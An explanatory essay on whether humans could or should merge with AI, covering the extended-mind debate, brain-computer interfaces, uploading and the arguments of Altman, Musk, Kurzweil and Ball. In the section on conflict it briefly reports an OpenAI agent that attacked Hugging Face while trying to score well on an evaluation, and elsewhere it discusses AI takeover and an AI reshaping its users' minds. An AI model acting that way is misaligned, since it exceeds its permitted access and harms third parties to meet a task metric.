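People use the word "merger" for at least seven arrangements, which the table lists roughly from the loosest connection to the tightest.

| Degree | What joins with what | Who sets the goals | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on an outside device | Memory and planning with a phone, map or search engine | The person, within the choices the device offers | Yes, with some loss of skill |
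| Close attachment to a chatbot | Feelings and confidences with a companion program | The person, and the company that shapes the chatbot's character | Easily in practice, but sometimes painfully |
| Work shared continuously with a language model | Reasoning and writing with the model's output | The person, for as long as they keep choosing and correcting | Yes, though unaided ability may have faded |
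| An interface that reads the brain | Neural activity with software that decodes it | The person, if the decoding is accurate | The user can switch it off, but taking out an implant needs surgery |
| An interface that also writes to the brain | Neural activity with software that can alter it | Uncertain, because the software may influence what the person wants | Stimulation can stop, but its effects may last |
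| Gradual replacement of brain tissue | The remaining brain with artificial parts | The person, if the parts do what the tissue did | No, once the tissue is gone |
| Uploading | The whole mind with a computer | The upload, subject to whoever runs the computer | No, if scanning destroys the brain |

Control doesn't follow the same order. Someone who does whatever a trusted chatbot suggests has given up more control than someone who moves a cursor through electrodes. The company behind a chatbot can also change it without asking users. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it to paying customers within days because so many users protested at losing a familiar companion.

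*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that users often have evidence that companies lack about whether a chatbot extends their thinking, supports it or makes them harmfully dependent. This is fair when applied to how useful the chatbot has been, but less convincing about dependence, which people are often slow to notice in themselves.

Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, distinguish tools from enhancements. A calculator does arithmetic for its owner without changing the owner's mathematical ability, whereas an enhancement changes how the person functions. If merging with AI requires enhancement, then using phones, chatbots and language models doesn't count as merging, however much people use them. This distinction assumes that the calculator is separate from the person's mind, which some philosophers deny.

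### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a tool can be part of a mind is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. An opponent who replies that the notebook is outside Otto's head is assuming that beliefs must be inside the head, which is the point in dispute.

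They make a similar case about reasoning. A Tetris player can rotate a falling block mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on screen, which takes about a third as long. Clark and Chalmers imagine a future implant that could rotate the image as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button.

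Clark and Chalmers count an object as part of someone's mind only if the person relies on it much as Otto relies on his notebook. Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts what he reads without checking it. He also wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it at the time, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. They thought the internet would probably fail several conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting.

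Many people now fit that description. A language model on a phone is nearly always within reach and answers in seconds. But most of its answers are new to the user, who cannot have accepted them beforehand. The best candidate for a modern equivalent of the notebook is therefore the record an AI assistant keeps of its user's notes, plans and past conversations.

Trust is a harder condition to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance of the AI's output as the main way that human-AI teams go wrong. A careful user checks the model's answers, so the model fails the condition, and the paper concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". By Clark and Chalmers's standard, a careless user has therefore merged more fully than a careful one. Some philosophers avoid this result by loosening the standard. The paper prefers "AI extenders", which can add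 to a person's abilities without automatic trust. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category halfway between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. The category fits cases where someone accepts a suggested sentence that they would not have written but recognise as what they meant.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the whole approach. They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a mind merely because it interacts closely with one. The nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle, but they are not part of it. By the same reasoning, someone could use an AI model all day and trust it completely, and the model would still be separate from their mind. Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that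 thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed that they do.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a mathematician's pencil, like a single neuron, can be part of a larger system that thinks, even though it doesn't think by itself. This answers the charge of a simple fallacy but doesn't establish which larger systems think. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher also deny that there is a fallacy, and they suggest that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means.

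Adams and Aizawa argued that brains and devices process information differently. Part of their evidence was that a brain can handle language, recognise faces and drive a car, while phones, personal computers and DVD players cannot. That evidence is out of date, because software can now do all three. Software may still do them differently from a brain, but a gap in ability no longer shows this.

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, raises a difficulty that matters more for merger. She imagines Elsa, who once agreed to let a demon choose her beliefs. The demon has controlled her thoughts ever since. It is always present, its messages need no decoding, and Elsa cannot help accepting them. It therefore meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions and would count as part of her mind, although it seems a clear case of control from outside. Gertler concludes that only the thoughts and feelings a person is having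 at the moment are strictly part of the mind. Even if one rejects that conclusion, which would exclude most of Inga's memories as well as Otto's notebook, the example shows that availability and trust are not enough to tell a system that assists a person from one that controls them.

The extended mind thesis may be true, but it gives merger less support than enthusiasts might hope. If using a notebook as Otto does counts as merging with it, people merged with paper thousands of years ago, and merging with AI continues an old habit. Clark takes roughly this view in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he says it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems". Present AI use is a merger only in this weak sense. But Altman and Musk want merger because they expect it to change the balance between humans and machines, and the long use of such tools is no reason to expect that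 change.

### Cyborgism

In 2023 some AI safety researchers proposed a closer way of working with language models, which they called cyborgism. They preferred to use models that simply continued a text, rather than the helpful assistants that companies were training. Their main tool, Loom, generated several continuations and showed them as branches of a tree. The user followed one branch, deleted others, edited a phrase and generated again. After many rounds the text could closely reflect the user's purposes even if the user had typed very little of it. The researchers hoped AI could help with safety research while the human remained the only source of goals, so that nobody had to build an agent with its own goals.

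Critics doubted that the human was doing all the steering, because the model determined which branches the human could choose from. No one had a test for whether a person was still in control. Users reported that the line between their own thoughts and the generated text could disappear. One felt more like themselves while working this way, and another lost sleep and warned that the model would keep extending a gloomy train of thought. A few people's recollections can't show how common either experience is, but they describe a person and a model working more as one than in ordinary chatbot use, without any surgery.

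### What brain-computer interfaces can do

Neuralink's implant, the N1, is about the size of an American quarter. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and the implant sends the data wirelessly to a computer or phone. To train the software, the user imagines making a movement while the software learns which patterns of activity go with it. The software can then use new activity to move a cursor.

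Forlini (2026) reports in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* that about 26 people now use Neuralink's implant, up from seven a year earlier. All have severe disabilities. A rival company, Synchron, has put its Stentrode in 15 people, five of them in the past year. Surgeons insert the Stentrode through a blood vessel, so they don't need to open the skull, but its electrodes sit farther from the neurons and pick up a coarser signal. Will Biederman, who developed the chip in Neuralink's first implants, estimates in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) that only about a hundred people have ever had an implanted interface.

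No brain implant that lets people operate a computer is on the US market yet. Forlini says this of brain implants in general, but doctors have used deep brain stimulators, which send pulses into the brain to relieve tremor, since the 1990s. In 2013 American regulators also approved an epilepsy implant that detects unusual brain activity and responds with a pulse. A device that both reads from the brain and writes to it has been on sale for more than a decade, though its users are not considered to have merged with AI.

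Restoring speech is the most impressive thing brain-computer interfaces have done so far. In 2026 millions of people watched a Neuralink video of a man with ALS, a disease that destroys control of the muscles, speaking to his wife in a reconstruction of his own voice. How long an implant keeps working matters more than how well it performs on video. זרחין (2026) points out in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, that university laboratories have been turning brain activity into speech for years, and that one patient in California has been doing this at home for more than two years.

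Nobody can yet say with much confidence how reversible a brain implant is after ten years. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published studies and found that they were small, the same patients sometimes appeared in more than one, long-term follow-up was incomplete, and data on devices that surgeons had removed were limited. Tu also lists the loss of abilities that users have come to depend on as a harm.

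Interfaces that write to the brain are cruder. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander) describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulated the brain to help recovery and also let the patient control a computer by thought. CorTec believes this is the first documented case of one implant doing both. Science Corp won European clearance in July 2026 to sell an implant that restores some vision to blind people, but it sits in the eye, according to *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026). Both devices deliver simple stimulation, not facts, arguments or a language model's answers.

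### The plans to avoid surgery

Healthy people are unlikely to want holes in their skulls, so several companies hope to read the brain without drilling. Merge Labs, which Altman backs and in which OpenAI invested in January 2026, is developing an interface that uses ultrasound. Biederman's new company, Bridge Neurotech, is taking the same approach and was enrolling volunteers for its first human study in October, as Constantin reports. Ultrasound can track changes in blood flow, which follow neural activity after a short delay. It is therefore promising for seeing which regions are active, but poorly suited to following the rapid signals of individual neurons.

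Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, found the company still testing separate parts of the technology and running some experiments on mice. The cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up. Subsense plans to begin with medical uses and sell to consumers later, but it has not shown that the method works in a person.

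Conduit is trying to turn thoughts into text with sensors outside the head. It records people's brain activity while they do things such as writing, then trains a model to predict what they wrote. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, reports that the predictions get closer in meaning to the real text as the data grow. Conduit represents meanings as lists of numbers and scores each prediction by how closely its list points in the same direction as the correct one. This score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of data, so if going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 raised it by a certain amount, the same rise again would take 90,000 more hours.

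That result is real and explains why Conduit is collecting so much data, but it doesn't show how often the model gets a sentence right. Bashkansky, who joined the company in July, gives no such figure. She compares the current stage to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that wrote fluently but often made little sense. She predicts much greater progress, imagining a headband in 2027 that passes her reactions to an AI agent every ten seconds and an AI in 2035 that feels like another limb.

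In her 2027 scene, Bashkansky is only vaguely annoyed by a paragraph when the software works out what she would probably say, writes the instruction and sends it without asking her. Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, told Forlini that an interface might one day detect that its user was hungry, infer what the user was hungry for, and take the next reasonable step, perhaps before the user was aware of wanting anything. Both describe this as a convenience. But a person who never formed the intention didn't quite set the goal, and could find it hard to tell a correct guess from a suggestion, so Gertler's problem could arise even if the interface never wrote to the brain.

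### Nanobots, replacement parts and uploads

Kurzweil expects a more ambitious technology than any of these companies is building. He has predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. Each robot would have to fit through a vessel less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. It would also need power, a way to exchange signals with particular neurons, and a way to communicate through the skull, and it would have to operate without causing clots, overheating tissue or provoking the immune system. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so one robot for every thousand would mean about 86 million robots. Subsense's particles are a small step in this direction, but the cap would do the work Kurzweil assigns to the robots.

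In 1988, Moravec imagined replacing brain tissue piece by piece with artificial parts. Each part would have to respond as the old tissue did and go on learning as it would have. Probably the closest experiment to date came in 2018, when Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory device on epilepsy patients. The device recorded signals entering part of the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. It then predicted what that part should send out and stimulated the cells accordingly. The patients' scores on memory tests improved by roughly a third. However, the device worked alongside living tissue and had learned the correct outputs from it.

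To upload a whole brain, engineers would have to preserve it, map every connection and work out how each cell behaves before they could run a model of it. Mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 scientists published the full wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on that map correctly predicted which neurons would respond when a fly tasted sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about half a billion connections. The project had also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos.

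A scan of a comparable piece of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes. The whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so scanning all of it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. Faster microscopes and cheaper storage could eventually make this feasible, and AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons.

Turning a map into a working mind looks harder. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later modellers still could not reproduce all of its behaviour from the diagram. The wiring does not show how strong each connection is, or how brain chemicals and learning change it. An upload that could not form new memories would be unlikely to be what Altman had in mind, even if it were accurate in every other way. A 2025 method should help, because it uses ordinary light microscopes to reveal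 wiring and some of the relevant molecules together.

Nectome, the company he signed up with, works only on preservation. Its process pumps chemicals through the blood vessels to fix the brain's structure in place, then cools the brain for long-term storage. The process works best if it begins before the brain decays, so in 2018 Nectome proposed using it on terminally ill people under anaesthesia, which would kill them. Komando (2026) states in the headline of *Musk wants a chip in your skull* that Altman paid to have his brain uploaded, but Nectome offered a place on a waiting list for a refundable deposit. A preserved brain would still need all the other steps, and even a perfect copy would leave open whether the original person had survived.

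### Two test cases

Noland Arbaugh lost the use of his body below the neck in 2016. For eight years he operated a computer by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and he can now move a cursor and play chess by thinking. In *The Merge*, Vance reasonably calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg, but goes too far in describing him as having AI fused into his brain.

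Arbaugh's implant relies on AI software to interpret the signals from his brain. When many of the implant's threads pulled back from his brain in the weeks after surgery, Neuralink recovered much of the lost performance by changing the program. But the program only works out where he wants the cursor to go. When he plays chess, he chooses the moves himself, and the implant doesn't help him judge which is best. If it also sent the position to a chess engine, and the engine's choice came to him as though it were his own idea, he would be much closer to merging with AI.

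An engineer can direct AI agents all day without an implant. The engineer describes a goal, and the agents plan the work, write and test the code, and report back, perhaps while the engineer is asleep. Losing the agents would reduce the engineer's problem-solving ability far more than losing the implant would reduce Arbaugh's. Yet the engineer and the agents exchange only occasional messages, and a good engineer checks the agents' work. Managers work with staff in the same way. Clark and Chalmers allow that a secretary or collaborator might partly hold a person's beliefs, but few managers would say they had merged with their staff.

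*The collaboration code*, an analysis of how people use a chatbot for work, gives some reason to treat delegating and collaborating as different relationships. In the kinds of task where people worked back and forth with the chatbot most, they made less use of the mode in which it reasons at length by itself. The tasks themselves may partly explain the difference, since debugging code requires long reasoning regardless of who asks for it. Still, an engineer who mostly delegates seems further from merging with AI than a writer who accepts, rejects and reshapes a model's sentences.

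An implant is therefore not enough for merger, and it may not be necessary either. Arbaugh's implant links his brain directly to a machine, but the machine does none of his thinking. The engineer does share the thinking with machines, though they remain separate. The test that Adams and Maher propose, responsibility, also suggests that they are separate, because the employer will blame the engineer if the code fails. The engineer could remove the separation by approving everything unread, which would satisfy the condition of automatic trust. But the agents would then be doing the work and making the decisions, which would be closer to succession than to merger.

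## The argument that humans should merge with AI

People who want to merge with AI often combine two reasons. One is that humans will have to join superintelligence because they could never compete with it. The other is that joining would be good in itself, as the next step in extending their minds with tools, which humans have done since they began to write. The first, defensive reason makes merger sound urgent and is also easier to check step by step.

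### The defensive argument

Altman gave the best-known version in "The Merge", his short essay of 2017. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Superhuman AI is coming, and nobody will stop it.
2. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.
3. In a conflict with superhuman AI, unaided humans would lose.
4. Humans who had merged with AI would share its interests, or at least keep pace with it.

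The argument's conclusion is that humans should merge with AI. Altman states the claims about inevitability and conflict outright but leaves the reader to infer who would probably lose. He supports the claim that merging would help mostly with the hope that everyone will want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario", which is weaker than predicting that it would work.

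Musk reached the same conclusion from a different fear. At a technology conference in 2016 he said that even a benign superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like its pets, and that he disliked the idea of being a house cat. He proposed a digital layer connected to the brain. His worry applies even if AI never turns against people, because they could be treated well and still have no say in major decisions. Altman's version works only if merged humans and AI want the same things, while Musk's requires merged humans to think and act at close to the AI's speed. In October 2026 Musk compared humanity's prospects to those of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and by then he seemed to expect roughly the outcome he had hoped to prevent.

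Altman returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*, which leaves out most of his earlier defence of merging, including the rival species and the bootloader. He writes that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will probably decide to "plug in" while many others live much as they do now. He suggests that scientists might achieve high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces by about 2035. He evidently still takes the hardware seriously, since The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reports that his interface company was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched.

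The later essay is more reassuring. But if two kinds of being that want dominance are bound to clash, as the earlier essay claims, then people who plug in might also clash with people who don't. Altman has either given up that premise or not applied it to a world in which only some people merge.

### Merger as an old habit

Kurzweil's case for merging does not depend on superintelligence being a threat. In his books he describes humans as the species that goes beyond its limits by making tools. About two million years ago, he argues, our ancestors' brains gained more neocortex, which eventually made language, art and science possible. The skull could not keep growing, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Connecting the neocortex to computers would let the expansion continue without that limit, and he expects it to bring kinds of thought that people today cannot imagine,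 just as other primates cannot imagine a symphony.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, prefers the example of writing. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, from early 2024, he points out that writing let people look at their own thoughts and so follow chains of reasoning too long to hold in memory. Its inventors could not have known it would do this. Ball suspects AI will change thinking as deeply. He imagines someone with a half-formed essay in mind, including connections between ideas that they haven't consciously noticed. A device would read those connections and pass them to an AI, which would write the essay in seconds.

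Ball expects the first such devices to be headphones or headsets that require no surgery. He also makes the defensive argument that enhancing the brain is probably the only way to keep up with the complexity that AI will create. But he admits that nobody knows whether enhancement would be enough, and that a better user interface might be enough instead.

Writing is a good reason to doubt that a mind must stay as nature made it. It is a weaker precedent for merging with an AI that can pursue aims, because a page does not act on its own or compete with its readers. The expansion of the neocortex is also an imperfect precedent, because natural selection had hundreds of thousands of years to weed out harmful changes. Kurzweil and Ball give a reason to want tools that extend thought, but whether a particular AI is such a tool depends on what it does once someone has connected to it.

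### Whether anyone could stop superintelligence

Altman argues that AI is unstoppable because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. That may be true over centuries, but his argument concerns the next few decades, and societies have held back feasible technologies for that long. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2018, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Human cloning is easier to hold back than AI, though, because a cloned human would be of little use to armies and companies, while AI is valuable to both.

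Ball objects to stopping because he thinks hard limits would commit governments to using force anywhere in the world to control software, which anyone can copy for free. The alternatives he sees are to put every AI data centre under a global institution or to destroy them. He is right that controlling finished software would require intrusive surveillance. Training the most capable models is easier to monitor because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Few factories can make these chips, and making them depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. That would give governments some leverage for as long as training remained expensive.

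According to an essay in Arc, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares each put the chance of disaster from superintelligence at 95% or more and call for a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. They may not get one. But Altman's essay ends with a plea for worldwide coordination, and if countries can coordinate on how to merge with AI, they might also be able to coordinate on slowing its development. Slowing down is harder in one respect, because any country that cheated would gain an advantage.

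The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who want to go beyond human limits nearly always describe doing so as both a contest and an inevitability. That combination is convenient for the head of an AI company like Altman, who was helping to decide the future he forecast.

The claim that AI won't be stopped is therefore a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't rule out choosing to stop. The defensive argument gives even people who favor merging a reason to want superintelligence delayed. Today's implants don't do any thinking for their users, and if superintelligence arrives before much better ones do, no implant will be adequate for merging with it.

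### Whether conflict would follow

Two species are likely to fight if both want something that only one can have, but the assumption that AI would want to dominate needs defending. Animals compete for territory and status because ancestors that did so left more descendants. AI systems have no such history, and a system could be excellent at chemistry without any preference about who runs the world.

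But an AI system can come into conflict with people without wanting power for its own sake, because almost any ambitious task is easier with more money, more computers and nobody able to interrupt. For example, the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was only trying to do well on an evaluation. This example is consistent with a more modest premise, that powerful AI systems may clash with people over whatever their tasks require. That premise is a reason to merge with AI, but it is at least as direct a reason to give AI systems better aims and less freedom to act.

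In October 2026, Torres challenged Altman's picture on different grounds, arguing that people who look forward to a utopia run by AI have not thought about how the world would get from human rule to AI rule. Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people would oppose such a takeover, and doubts that learning more about uploading and space colonies would change their minds. On this view, the dangerous conflict could begin between the few humans who wanted to hand power to AI and the many who opposed it. Torres presents this as a hypothesis and advocates only debate and persuasion.

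Torres asserts this count without survey evidence, and some people plainly do want AI to take over. But the argument requires only a large number of determined opponents, which is easy to believe. Such opposition also makes merger look less like a way to avoid conflict. Ball expects people who merge to outcompete those who refuse, "perhaps comically so", and those who refuse may not accept this quietly.

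The prediction that unaided humans would lose is hard to dispute if AI is as capable as Altman expects. But humans could get help against a hostile AI without merging, by using other AI systems that remained tools, as Suleyman proposes. Advocates of merging have to show that this would fail, and that joining with AI would succeed where controlling it from outside had not.

### Whether joining with AI would align its aims

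In an early reply to Altman, Hudson (2017) pointed out that the essay "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". The argument has a problem even if the machines agree to merge. If an AI's aims conflict with those of the people it joins, a connection to their brains would let it learn more about what they were thinking, and a device that could also write to the brain might let it change their minds. The two sides could end up on the same team because the AI had altered its human members, much as the demon in Gertler's thought experiment controls Elsa. If the AI already shares people's aims, it would be safe to live beside, and nobody would need to merge with it for protection.

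By 2025 Altman had partly accepted this order of events. *The Gentle Singularity* puts solving the alignment problem first, meaning making sure AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. He also reinterpreted his main example. In 2017 he treated phones and social feeds as proof that the merge had begun, writing that phones "control us" and that he was angry and unhappy more often as a result. In 2025 he cited social feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Together, these accounts imply that the first merger joined people to systems that worked against them, and that years of close use did not fix this.

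Enthusiasts have a better reply than the one in Altman's essay. People could add small amounts of machine intelligence to their own minds over many years, instead of connecting themselves to a finished superintelligence. The machine part would never have existed separately or had separate aims, and people could reject any addition that seemed to be changing them for the worse. Ball adds that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to write it down. An AI with access to brain activity might learn what its user cares about, and so serve that user better.

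Merging could help with alignment if it helps AI understand people, although a system can know exactly what someone wants and use that knowledge to keep them scrolling. Growing a superintelligence out of a person is the most attractive form of merger but the slowest. Other developers could build a separate AI in the meantime, and merged humans would have to keep up with it.

### The bandwidth argument

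Musk believes the main obstacle to keeping up with AI is the slow connection between brains and computers. People have rich thoughts, he reasons, but have to type them with their thumbs. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he has said. "It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister (2024) quote this remark in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, under the heading "The Musk illusion", and argue that thinking is as slow as typing.

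They measure speed in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of new information, and the typist conveys about ten bits a second.

Musk could answer that this only shows how slow fingers are, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and specifying one takes about 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second while hardly using his hands. World-class memorisers of playing cards take in about 18 bits a second. The senses collect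 around a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of that information.

Speech looks faster than typing, at about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. Part of the gap comes from the method, because that figure is based on how predictable each syllable is from only the one before it. Measured the same way as typing, a lecture at a comfortable pace carries about 13 bits a second. Even 39 bits a second is tiny by computing standards.

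Brain implants now match the speed of hands on some tasks. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second and that one Neuralink user passed 10 within a week. Choosing the right square from a thousand on a screen conveys about 10 bits, so 10 bits a second is equivalent to about one correct click a second.

Implants transmit language more slowly. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark, Peracha and colleagues, 2026) followed a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. He averaged 56.1 words a minute, or about 4.7 bits a second by the typist's measure. He rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences correct or mostly correct, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows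 people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the faster of two users typed 110 characters a minute, or about 1.8 bits a second.

In *Think Fast*, the implant company Paradromics announced the highest figure, more than 200 bits a second. Its researchers played tones to sheep, recorded activity in the part of the brain that handles sound, and used software to work out which tones the sheep had heard. The result shows how much the device can pick up about a sound that someone else has chosen, but not how fast an animal or person can express a thought.

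| Activity or device | Bits a second | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 | Text from an expert typist |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 | Perception with little movement |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables, by a more generous method |
| Neuralink cursor | More than 10 | Choosing targets on a screen |
| Speech implant used at home | 4.7 | Text, at 56.1 words a minute |
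| Typing implant | 1.8 | Text, at 110 characters a minute |
| Paradromics implant in sheep | More than 200 | Recognising tones that the sheep heard |

After Neuralink's second human implant, Musk predicted that within years such devices would beat the existing record "by orders of magnitude", as quoted in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. He may well be right about recording signals from the brain, but Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects the gains to shrink when it comes to getting thoughts out of it. More electrodes give a clearer signal and fewer errors, but the user still has to form an intention and confirm it. Before someone speaks, the brain may prepare several words and reject all but one. A device that transmitted every candidate would send more data without the person having said any more.

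Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, has a commercial interest in fast implants, but he calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a 1959 telephone modem could carry everything a person wanted to do, even if an interface had access to the whole brain. He defends high bandwidth for a different reason, which he illustrates with an imaginary carnival game. The player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice is worth only one bit, and a robot could make the throw, but the player would then lose the feel of the ball and all the fun. This is a good argument for building better prosthetic limbs, but it doesn't support Musk's case for implants, which is about speed.

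In Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023), the engineer Vikash Gilja suggests that Musk imagines one person's mental picture appearing directly in another person's brain. That would be a new way to communicate rather than a faster form of speech. A picture might convey a machine part better than several paragraphs. Zheng and Meister would probably expect the picture to be less detailed than it felt, because people overestimate how much they take in even from a scene in front of them.

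The figure of 10 bits a second is a crude estimate that covers only tasks with a clear measure of success, and Jiang leaves open the possibility that plans or meanings flow faster inside the brain than behaviour shows. But even if the estimate were much too low, humans would still be far slower than AI. A language model that wrote 75 words a second would produce about 375 bits a second on the typist's scale, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once.

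### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Even with a perfect connection to an AI, the human brain would still be slow, and it would be a bottleneck like the ones Thorstad expects in AI research. Suppose a job takes an unaided person 100 hours, and a merged person hands 95 hours of it to an AI that works a thousand times faster. The AI would finish its part in about six minutes, but the person would still need five hours for the rest. The whole job would take about 5.1 hours, making the merged person nearly 20 times faster than before. An AI that could do the whole job alone would finish in six minutes.

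If the brain must handle a share h of the work and the AI does the rest s times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s). However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h, which is 20 when the brain's share is 5%.

| Speed of the AI | Speed-up if the brain does 5% | Speed-up if the brain does 1% | Speed-up with no human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
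| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 91.0 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 20 | 100 | No limit |

Working 20 times faster would give a merged person an enormous advantage over other people, and many may want to merge for that reason alone. But the merged person falls further behind an AI with no human part as that AI improves, so merging is a poor strategy for competing with superintelligence.

The calculation assumes that the AI could do the brain's share as well as the person does. If human judgement improved the result, a slower partnership might still win. This happened in chess for some years after 1998, when strong players working with computers could beat computers playing alone. Then the programs improved until their human partners had little to add. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse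 on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help on tasks where the human was better than the AI, and there would be few such tasks with a superintelligence.

### Setting goals without doing the work

Humans could avoid the bottleneck by leaving most of the work to AI. Ball imagines each person as the chief executive of a vast company of AI workers, limited mainly by the quality of their goals. An hour of typing at 10 bits a second produces about 7,200 words, plenty to explain what one wants. The brain's share of a month-long project could be far below 1%.

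Having people only set goals is probably the most practical answer to the problem of speed, but it removes the reason for merging, because they can do that with a keyboard. They are delegating, like the engineer whose agents work overnight, and their safety depends on whether the AI follows instructions. Checking the results is harder than giving the orders. A person who reads four words a second would need almost 19 hours to read what a single model could write in one hour, so they would have to rely on summaries, most likely from another AI.

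### Speeding up the brain

Engineers might instead improve the brain itself. According to Arc, Yudkowsky and Soares have some hope for this because more intelligent descendants might find a way to build superintelligence safely. Their plan requires the ban to come first, since a genetically enhanced child would still need about twenty years to grow up.

Raising the brain's speed may be harder than raising its intelligence. Jiang points out that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but many of their electrical rhythms have nearly the same timing. One explanation is that the brain has to match its timing to the muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. Modest improvements could fit within that system, but a brain that formed intentions a thousand times faster would need a different system.

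Replacing neurons with faster artificial parts could remove the brain's speed limit, but replacing them all would leave no biological brain, and the resulting mind would be a kind of upload. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* describes even the future Altman hopes for as the extinction of our species.

### The precedent of symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, doubts that humans and AI are rival species. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that some of the greatest advances in evolution came when separate organisms joined together. More than a billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another cell. Its descendants, the mitochondria, now supply most of the energy in the cells of animals and plants.

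He and his colleagues also saw something similar in software. They filled a computer's memory with thousands of short strings of random code, then repeatedly picked two, joined them, ran the result as a program and split it again. They didn't reward any particular behavior. After millions of these encounters, self-copying programs appeared. Agüera y Arcas attributes their growing complexity largely to smaller pieces of code combining. In his view, humans and their technology already form a partnership of this kind, with AI as its newest member.

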